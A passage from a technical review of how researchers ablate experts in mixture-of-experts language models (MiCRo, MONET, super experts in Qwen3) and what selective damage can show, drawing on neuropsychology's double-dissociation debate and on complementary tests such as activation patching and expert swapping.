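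FlexOlmo avoids a common objection to ablation, that it creates combinations of parts that never occurred in training. Each private expert was trained with only the public expert, so the full model combines private experts that were not trained together. Keeping one private expert and removing the others therefore brings the model closer to an arrangement used in training.

### Labels that assign text to experts

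AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, used labels to decide which expert learned from which words. They gave each layer of a pretrained language model four experts, named Language, Logic, Social and World after networks in the human brain. They collected 3,055 examples of logical, social and general reasoning, had GPT-4o label each phrase with one of the four names, and trained the matching expert on it. They then trained the router on the same examples, and finally the whole model on a large set of instructions without labels. Routing changed very little during this last stage, but the experts' functions could still have changed.

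They then removed one expert at a time. In their online demonstration, the *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, a disabled expert's share goes to the remaining experts, so this is closer to masking than to zeroing. Accuracy on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, fell substantially when the Logic expert was removed and rose slightly when the Social expert was removed. The labels were meant to produce this pattern. The tests were also close to the training material, since 100 of the labelled examples for the Logic expert came from GSM8K.

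The results were less clear on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. GPT-4o had sorted the subtests of both by expert, but removing the World expert also significantly hurt performance on the BBH subtests labelled "social". The sorting may be partly responsible. The social group includes a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, as well as recommending films and judging whether statements about sport are plausible, which both depend heavily on general knowledge.

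Removing the Language expert lowered scores on every benchmark, usually to chance, though MATH scores fell less. It would therefore fail any test of selectivity, which isn't surprising because it had no dataset of its own and its labelled phrases came from the same reasoning texts as those of the other three experts. The labels record what the designers intended each expert to learn, whereas Mittal and colleagues knew the true functions in their study. AlKhamissi and colleagues chart the drops in accuracy but set no threshold for selectivity, so their results are hard to compare with those for Command A+.

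Another measure gave a different result for the Social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied three tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks by finding regions that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to another. For each test, they selected the 1% of the model's units with the strongest preference. The test for language found units mainly in the Language expert, and the test for demanding mental work found them mainly in the Logic expert. The test for reasoning about other people's beliefs did not find them mainly in the Social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that this test had too few stimuli, since it used 10 pairs and the others used 240 and 100. Social text could also go to the Social expert without any of its units responding specifically to beliefs.

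AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained a version in which they assigned the first-stage examples to experts at random, which is very close to the control that their ablations need. If removing single experts from this version also damaged some subjects more than others, the labels could not be the cause. It would be an imperfect negative control, because some specialisation could still develop in the last stage of training. But they use this version mainly to compare benchmark scores.

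The later conference version, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), removes experts from a baseline mixture and reports the baseline's best score with either one expert or none removed. This score can't be lower than the intact baseline's, so it can't show whether removing an expert also causes selective damage in the baseline.

### Many small experts without labels

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, tried to get specialised experts without using labels. They reasoned that an expert in an ordinary mixture has to cover unrelated concepts because there are so few experts, so their model, MONET, has 262,144 in each layer. To save memory, they built the experts from shared parts. In one of their two designs, expert (i, j) computes

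E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + b′_j

where σ is a nonlinear function. There are 512 choices for the first part, i, and 512 for the second, j, which gives 512 × 512 combinations. The training loss also penalises the router for failing to favour one expert strongly. Two of these experts can have half of their parameters in common, so they are less separate in structure than the experts of an ordinary mixture.

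Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a programming language if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that language as for any other. They then deleted each language's experts from a version of MONET trained on code, and measured the share of problems it could solve within 100 attempts. The changes in percentage points were:

| Language of the deleted experts | Experts deleted | Same language | Average of the other five | Worst of the other five |
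|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | −30.6 | −1.1 | −2.9 (Lua) |
| C++ | 64,619 | −15.2 | −1.8 | −3.5 (Python) |
| Java | 81,945 | −20.4 | −1.8 | −5.3 (Python) |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | −9.1 | −1.4 | −3.1 (PHP) |
| Lua | 48,621 | −15.7 | −0.6 | −2.5 (PHP) |
| PHP | 53,336 | −26.6 | −1.1 | −3.0 (Python) |

These results are much cleaner than those for Command A+. In five of the six rows, the largest off-target drop is less than a third of the on-target drop. In the sixth, JavaScript, it exceeds a third by less than 0.1 points. The number of experts removed doesn't explain the damage. Deleting the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 points, while deleting three times as many JavaScript experts lowered it by 0.2.

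However, the method picks experts that the router uses relatively little for other languages. Removing an expert that the model hardly uses can't do much harm, so low off-target damage was likely from the start. The large on-target drops are more informative, but neither these results nor those for school subjects below include a control that removes randomly chosen experts, let alone one that matches them for how heavily the model uses them.

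Given the description of a Python function, the altered model sometimes wrote shell commands or the opening of a C program. The deleted experts may have helped the model keep writing in Python more than they helped it work out how to solve the problem. That would still be a distinct function, but a narrower one than "knowledge of Python".

### Average and worst off-target damage

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 groups of MMLU subjects, and compared MONET with OLMoE and with a similar-sized model without experts that they had trained on the same data. For that model, they suppressed individual neurons chosen for each subject. Averaging the changes they plot gives approximately:

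| Model | Average fall in the targeted subject | Average fall in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MONET | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |
| OLMoE | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Model without experts | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

OLMoE had the largest on-target damage, but its off-target damage was about half of its on-target damage, compared with about 7% in MONET. If Park and colleagues had tested only the targeted subjects, OLMoE would have looked the most specialised. The comparison is not entirely fair to OLMoE, because none of its experts met the rule used for MONET. Park and colleagues instead removed whichever expert was most often the most active for the subject, and that expert could be active on many other subjects too.

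Their fourth model was Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, and they suppressed its autoencoder features instead of experts. It appeared to lose accuracy in nearly every subject, whichever subject they targeted. Most of that loss came from inserting the autoencoders, which lowered biology accuracy from 53.83% to 49.14% before any features were suppressed. Suppressing the biology features then raised it slightly, to 49.33%. The chart nevertheless shows every change relative to 53.83%. When a removal method requires adding components to a model, the baseline should be measured after they are added, or the loss they cause will look like off-target damage from the removal.

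Whether MONET's expert groups pass depends on how we summarise the falls in the other subjects. 13 of the 14 groups pass if the average off-target fall must be no more than a third of the on-target fall, but only engineering and health pass if every other subject must meet that limit. Some of these failures are unsurprising because the subjects overlap. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered chemistry scores by 5.5 points and biology scores by 2.4, and deleting the biology experts lowered biology scores by 4.7 points and health scores by 1.9.

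Other failures may be noise. The business experts failed because deleting them lowered the engineering score by 2.1 points, which is only three questions on a 145-question test. With 13 other subjects to check, at least one is likely to show a moderate fall by chance. The programming results are more robust because they pass nearly as well on the worst case as on the average.

The starting scores were also low. MONET got 25.3% of the mathematics questions right, about what it would get by guessing. Deleting the mathematics experts lowered this to 22.2%, but that isn't evidence that the model lost mathematical ability, because it hadn't demonstrated any on this test. In chemistry, the fall from 29.6% to 24.1% removed its whole advantage over guessing.

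### Experts that add a single vector

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made experts so simple that we can write down exactly what each one adds. For a token's vector h, expert i contributes

gᵢ s(vᵢ · h) uᵢ

where s is a nonlinear function. The expert measures h along one direction, vᵢ, and adds some multiple of one fixed vector, uᵢ. The router gives each expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and selects the ones that lie in nearly the same direction as the token. The model has about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers.

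Because uᵢ is fixed, Ternovtsii and Bilak could list the words it makes more likely and use them to label the expert. They call these experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning each has a single meaning. But when they inspected all 8,192 experts, only about 15% clearly favoured words from one category, and 65% were moderately mixed. An expert that adds a single vector can still have several meanings, because one vector can raise the probability of many unrelated words.

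For each of four categories, they chose one expert, prevented the router from selecting it, and measured the change in the total probability of words in that category. They also tried the opposite intervention, steering, which shifts the token's position towards an expert from the category.

| Category | Change after blocking the expert | Change after blocking a random expert | Change after steering |
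|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% | +191% |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.0% | +41% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% | +63% |
| Linking words such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% | +7% |

The results of blocking and steering differ most for numbers. Blocking the number expert had no effect because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts, yet steering towards that category made number words much more likely. Steering shows what an expert and its neighbours can do when the router is pushed towards them, while blocking shows whether the model was relying on the expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak also found that steering works with an ordinary linear router, so it doesn't depend on the geometric design. They claim the design's advantage is that it makes suitable experts easier to find.

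Blocking the place expert also changed more than its label suggests. The model's whole distribution over next words shifted by 0.512 nats, measured by KL divergence (the average change in log-probability). If place words started with half of the probability and lost 23.2% of that share on every prompt, the loss alone would account for only about 0.03 nats. The rest must come from changes among place words, such as one city replacing another, from changes among other words, or from much larger falls in the probability of place words on a few prompts. The table reports only the intended category, so it can't show which.

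The random control is too easy to pass. Each token uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a randomly chosen expert would be inactive about 99% of the time, and blocking an inactive expert changes nothing. The zeros in that column would appear even if every active expert did the same job. The test in which Ternovtsii and Bilak rewrite the place expert's output vector has the same problem. The rewrite lowered the probability of place words by 45.8% and had no effect on control prompts, but it couldn't have affected any prompt where the router didn't select that expert. To reveal false specialisation, a control would have to block other experts that are just as active on the same prompts.

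## What can be inferred from selective damage

If removing an expert damages one task and spares others, it doesn't follow that the expert's function is to perform that task, even if the experiment had good controls. Neuropsychologists have debated the same inference since the 1950s, because they study the healthy mind partly through what patients can no longer do after brain damage. Most of their arguments also apply to ablation.

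### One task damaged, another spared

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) starts with psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber's 1955 discussion of why damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell visual patterns apart. The discussion involves two questions, whether other parts of the brain also serve this ability and whether the temporal lobes also serve other abilities. Removing one component and testing one task answers neither question.

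A single dissociation occurs when a removal damages one task and spares another, but the spared task may simply be easier. Davies cites an example from Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. This does not imply that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Similarly, removing an expert may harm competition mathematics and spare simple sums even if the expert contributes equally to both.

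### Why double dissociation seemed stronger

In a double dissociation, two patients show opposite patterns of impairment. Patient HM could repeat back six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Patient KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. A difference in difficulty between the two kinds of task can't easily explain both cases.

Shallice showed that even this pattern can come from a single system. Suppose that two tasks draw on one shared resource, and that a network performs both perfectly when intact. Removing component A leaves 70% of the resource, and removing component B leaves 20%. Task 1 tolerates mild damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines in proportion:

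| Component removed | Resource left | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 20% |

Two components may differ only in how much of a shared resource they supply, even if removing A harms task 2 more than task 1 and removing B harms task 1 more than task 2. This can happen when removing B harms both tasks more than removing A does. Shallice's remedy was to also compare the two removals on each task, requiring one to do more damage to task 1 and the other to do more damage to task 2. The Arabic and Spanish groups in Command A+ pass this check.

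Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, and proposed a stricter pattern called a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, set out the reasoning. Let p be the efficiency of a single process, and let performance on the two tasks be

t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p)

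If each function only rises or only falls as p increases, a graph of t₁ against t₂ must slope one way throughout. A reversed association breaks this rule, because performance on the two tasks changes in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another.

Ablation can produce this pattern with three conditions: the intact model, the model without A, and the model without B. If removing either component lowers the scores on both tasks, but one score is lower without A and the other is lower without B, then the scores move in opposite directions between the two removals. No single process of the kind described could produce both this change and the shared drop from the intact model. The assumption that each function slopes one way needs checking, because removing components sometimes improves a score, as it did when a model stopped answering "maybe"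 to medical questions.

Kadlec and van Rooij also correct Dunn and Kirsner on one point, noting that a reversed association shows there is more than one process but doesn't show that the processes are independent. In their counterexample, one task depends on the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, where p₂ = −p₁². Performance is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. Performance on the other task improves steadily with p₁, so the two tasks show a reversed association even though p₁ completely determines p₂.

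### A double dissociation between identical components

Separate processes can perform the same function. In an extreme case, a gated mixture can show a double dissociation between two components that compute exactly the same thing.

Suppose components A and B both output 10 on every input. The gate gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4 on task 1, and the reverse on task 2. A later layer subtracts 5 from the weighted sum to get the log-odds of the right answer. In the intact network the sum is always 10, so the log-odds are 5 and the network is right 99% of the time. Zeroing A's output reduces the sum to 4 on task 1 and 6 on task 2.

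| Component zeroed | Log-odds, task 1 | Rise in loss, task 1 | Log-odds, task 2 | Rise in loss, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A | −1 | 1.31 nats | 1 | 0.31 nats |
| B | 1 | 0.31 nats | −1 | 1.31 nats |

Each removal damages one task over four times as much as the other. The pattern crosses over, as Shallice required, and is also a reversed association. Off-target damage is 23% of on-target damage, which is well within the one-third limit and about the same as for the Arabic group in Command A+. Yet the components are copies, and the tasks differ only in which copy the gate mildly favors.

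Two further measurements would show that the components are copies. Zeroing A lowers the log-odds by 6 on task 1 and 4 on task 2, a ratio of two-thirds, so most of the apparent selectivity comes from the curve that turns log-odds into loss. If the researcher renormalised the remaining weight instead of zeroing, the surviving copy would supply the full 10 and neither removal would do any harm. The example shows that components can have a good selectivity ratio without differing in function. It doesn't show that the Arabic group works this way, particularly as Salomone and colleagues masked the router, which let other experts replace the removed ones.

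Different components can also share all their tasks. Dunn and Kirsner (2003), *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, began an exchange on the subject in the journal *Cortex*. One of the replies, Chater (2003), *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives everyday cases. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns, yet both foods go through the same digestive system. The systems for two tasks might likewise be almost identical, with only one tiny part specific to each.

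Another of Chater's cases applies more directly to mixtures of experts. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can't write but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures a leg can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes entirely from which back-ups each task has. When a researcher masks an expert, the expert the router substitutes may likewise be adequate for one task and poor for another, so selective damage would partly reflect how well the substitutes do each task.

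### Opposite deficits in artificial networks

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) is the best-known demonstration in a neural network that a double dissociation can occur without separate modules. Its model simulated an acquired reading disorder in which some patients read abstract words better and others read concrete words better. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) cites one patient who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and another who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

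Plaut's network learned to convert the spelling of 40 words into meaning through a layer of hidden units, and "clean-up" units then moved an approximate meaning towards the correct one. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. Removing connections from the spelling units mainly harmed abstract words, while removing those to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that words with more features made better use of the feedback connections and so depended less on the direct ones. Both sets of connections helped with every word, but to different degrees.

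Bullinaria accepts the result and says the disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged locations modules. Bullinaria's more substantial warning is that in a small network, one hidden unit can supply so much of an output's input that it acts as a module by itself, and removing a few units can then produce dissociations in any direction. In simulations with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total they fed into, but few were with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria found that avoiding such artefacts took tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units needed for the task. Anthony's network, with five states of four units each, could easily be small enough to have this problem.

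Malharin and colleagues repeated Plaut's experiment in a simpler network without hidden units. Spelling units connected directly to 113 units for features of meaning, which also connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired performance only on concrete words.

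The first result is less dramatic than the title suggests, because Malharin and colleagues counted a double dissociation whenever at least one copy favoured one task and at least one favoured the other, however slightly. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* points out, for a different network, that apparent double dissociations can be the two tails of a bell curve. Someone who damages a hundred networks, or tests a hundred groups of experts, and then picks the most lopsided result in each direction will usually find an apparent double dissociation. Two random groups would favour opposite tasks half the time if each were equally likely to favour either. This objection doesn't apply to double dissociations in groups that researchers chose in advance.

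### The defenders' reply

Davies argues that neuropsychologists look for the explanation that best accounts for all the evidence, and that a double dissociation can shift the balance even though other explanations remain possible. The critics attack a stricter rule, that separate modules must follow logically from a double dissociation. A single counterexample would refute a method that relied on this rule, but neuropsychologists never needed it, because no science deduces its theories from its data.

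The patient KF reportedly had impaired short-term memory but could still form new long-term memories. When Shallice first heard of the case, the dominant theory held that information entered long-term memory through short-term memory, so damage to short-term memory should have impaired new long-term learning too. Shallice said that this pattern was theoretically impossible. The finding counted heavily against that theory, but it didn't prove that memory has exactly two modules. Chater criticizes the general inference from dissociations to modules, but agrees that even a single dissociation can be powerful if a whole class of models can't reproduce it.

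The value of a double dissociation in an ablation study seems to depend on which rival explanations it makes less likely, so researchers have to name the rivals. For example, if removing the Arabic group of experts from Command A+ mainly damages its performance in Arabic, that is strong evidence against the idea that all the experts are interchangeable. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the group is simply used more on Arabic, because that would lead to the same damage.

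Researchers who study networks are better placed to draw inferences from selective damage than neuropsychologists, who rely on strong assumptions. To combine evidence from different patients, neuropsychologists assume that all healthy people share the same mental architecture. An ablation study doesn't need this assumption because it can remove component A, restore it and remove component B in the same network. Neuropsychologists also assume that damage removes components without adding new ones, and that the remaining components work as before. A network that receives no further training can't grow new components, but the remaining ones do behave differently when renormalisation amplifies them or when later layers compensate. Researchers can measure those changes directly.

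*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system whose parts the researchers damaged systematically, and argues that double dissociations typically will not reveal the modules of an arbitrary modular system. A model may therefore have real functional parts even if damage never produces a clean double dissociation between its tasks.

### Experts that support a task without performing it

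The super experts described earlier show how far a component's importance for a task can be from its function. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies just three among the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Removing them had very uneven effects, while removing random experts from the same layers had almost none:

| Test | Intact | Three super experts removed | Random experts removed |
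|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 77.8% | 56.0% | 77.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 59.6% | 39.3% | 59.5% |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 79.5% | 76.1% | 79.6% |

When all four tests are used, the group fails the one-third rule, because the damage to MMLU and HellaSwag is more than 40% of the damage to mathematics. A researcher who tested only mathematics and school science would have seen scores fall by 47 and 3 points, with no harm from random removals, and might have concluded that the group consisted of mathematics experts.

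The three experts appear to do something unrelated to mathematics. The router gives them very high scores on the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. Their outputs for that token are extremely large and add up over three early layers until a few numbers in the token's vector are far larger than the rest. Later attention layers direct most of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. When the researchers removed the super experts, attention to the first token fell by around 90%. Attention weights sum to one, so the lost attention must have gone to other tokens, where it presumably disturbed calculations throughout the model.

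Mathematics scores may fall most because the model has to write out a long solution, where one error can spoil the rest, while multiple-choice science only requires choosing among given answers. Results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this explanation. Removing its super experts raised perplexity on encyclopedia text from 3.33 to 5.18, or by about 0.44 nats, but cut its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 79% to zero.

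There is strong evidence that super experts create attention sinks, but it is less certain that losing the sinks causes all the damage, because removing an expert also removes anything else it does. A direct test would keep the super experts switched off and write only the missing large values back into the first token's vector. If the mathematics score recovered, we could conclude that the model needs these experts for mathematics only because they create the sinks.

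### Necessary, sufficient and understood

A component is necessary for a result if the result does not occur without it, and sufficient if supplying its contribution is enough to produce the result. Ablation provides evidence about necessity. The fact-recall experts that Bandarkar and colleagues found were often necessary, but making them more active did not help where the model had failed.

An expert may be necessary for recalling a fact without storing it. One expert might store the link between a species and its stone tools, another might turn the question into a form that lets a later layer find that link, and a third might carry the answer towards the output. Removing any of the three would stop the model from answering correctly. Bandarkar and colleagues infer from their experiment with reworded English questions that the experts involved are sensitive to surface wording. This sensitivity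 fits retrieval at least as well as storage, since the fact is the same however the question is worded.

Researchers can use ablation to find out where to look for a computation, but even when they know exactly which component matters and for what, they have to study its inputs and outputs to find out what it computes. Zeroing one of Mittal and colleagues' rule-learning modules, which computes αx₁ + βx₂, gives an error of α² + β². If that error is 5, the module may compute 2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ − x₂ or infinitely many other combinations. Removing the module again on more examples would only measure the error more precisely, but feeding it x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would reveal α.

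### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about the inside of a model using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to an expert, its three levels are:

| Level | Example of a question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Does the router choose this expert more often for Arabic? | Routing records |
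| Intervention | Does removing the expert raise the average loss on Arabic? | Ablation over a set of texts |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have answered this particular question correctly without the expert? | The same case with only the expert changed |

Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next. Engmann and colleagues say that using routing statistics to choose which experts to prune is a step from the first level to the second, and they compare it with two earlier failures. Attention weights did not predict what happened when researchers altered the corresponding inputs, and randomising a model's weights did not remove the maps that were supposed to show which parts of an input mattered.

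The second and third levels differ because averages can hide individual effects. If removing an expert turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers changed. Similarly, when Bandarkar and colleagues removed random experts from GLM, hundreds of answers changed but the overall score hardly moved.

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for ablation. A researcher can run a network twice on the same input, with the same random numbers, and change only one expert. No such comparison is possible for a patient with a brain injury. The remaining difficulty is deciding what "without the expert" means. The result may depend on whether the researcher zeroes the expert's output or lets the router choose a substitute, and on whether later layers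 are free to respond. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that a counterfactual requires a model of what is held fixed.

They also checked how often published wording is stronger than the evidence supports. They classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods justified. Typical examples used "encodes" or "the circuit" when the experiment had shown only that an intervention changed the output. The classification relied on common verbs, so it measures how a reader might interpret a sentence, not whether the finding is wrong. Still, the phrase "the Arabic experts" has the same problem. It implies that no other experts could do the work and that these do nothing else, but a rise in average loss doesn't establish either claim.

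### Tests that complement removal

#### Restoring an output

One way to test sufficiency is to run the model on a clean prompt that it answers correctly and save the component's contribution. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted prompt, for instance one with a name changed so that the answer is lost, and inserts the saved contribution. If s is the model's score for the original answer, the share recovered is

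(s_restored − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

With scores of 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after the insertion, the component recovers half of the difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of methods for studying networks from the inside, notes that inserting clean values into a corrupted run and corrupted values into a clean run provide different evidence about sufficiency and necessity. Each test has a blind spot that the other covers:

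| How A and B produce the answer | Removing A from a clean run | Restoring only A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No damage | Full recovery |
| Both are needed | Answer lost | No recovery |
| A does it alone | Answer lost | Full recovery |

In a gated mixture, the researcher should save gⱼEⱼ, the expert's output multiplied by its gate weight. If the router doesn't select the expert in the corrupted run, its weight there is zero, so restoring Eⱼ alone would change nothing. Bandarkar and colleagues ran a weaker test when they tried to activate their experts, because the experts still received the inputs of the failed run. Inserting the outputs those experts had produced in a language where the model succeeded would show whether the outputs were enough to correct the failure.

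#### Forcing and swapping

A researcher can also send an input through a component that the gate did not choose. Giving expert j's weight to expert k changes the output by gⱼ(Eₖ − Eⱼ). If the model does just as well, the two experts are interchangeable on that input, and any specialisation is in the gate's choice. A drop in performance is less informative, as with shuffled routers, because the input may be unlike those expert k was trained on.

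Swapping two components while leaving the gate alone tests whether it matters which of them gets which weight. The change in the output is

Δy = (g_A − g_B)(E_B − E_A)

The change in output from a swap is zero for the identical copies in the earlier example, so a swap would have exposed them immediately. It is also zero whenever the two gate weights are equal, however much the components' outputs differ, so a swap can miss a real difference between components that always receive equal weights. Shuffling a whole router, as Li, Chen and colleagues did, is a larger version of the same test and doesn't identify which pair caused the effect.

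#### Repeating the training

Each of these tests describes one trained network. A claim about what a design or a training method produces needs tests on several networks, since the roles of Anthony's states changed across seeds. Malharin and colleagues made ten damaged copies of each of ten networks, which separates variation due to training from variation due to the damage. Copies of different original networks were thoroughly intermixed in the results, which suggests that the outcome depended more on which connections the researchers happened to remove than on how each network had trained.

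Few groups can afford to train a large language model ten times, and comparing released versions of one model is not a full substitute. The same three super experts appear in the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and in the version trained further for use as an assistant. Both versions come from the same initial training run, so the match shows that the later training left these experts in place. Another initial run might put the same function in different experts or spread it over more experts.
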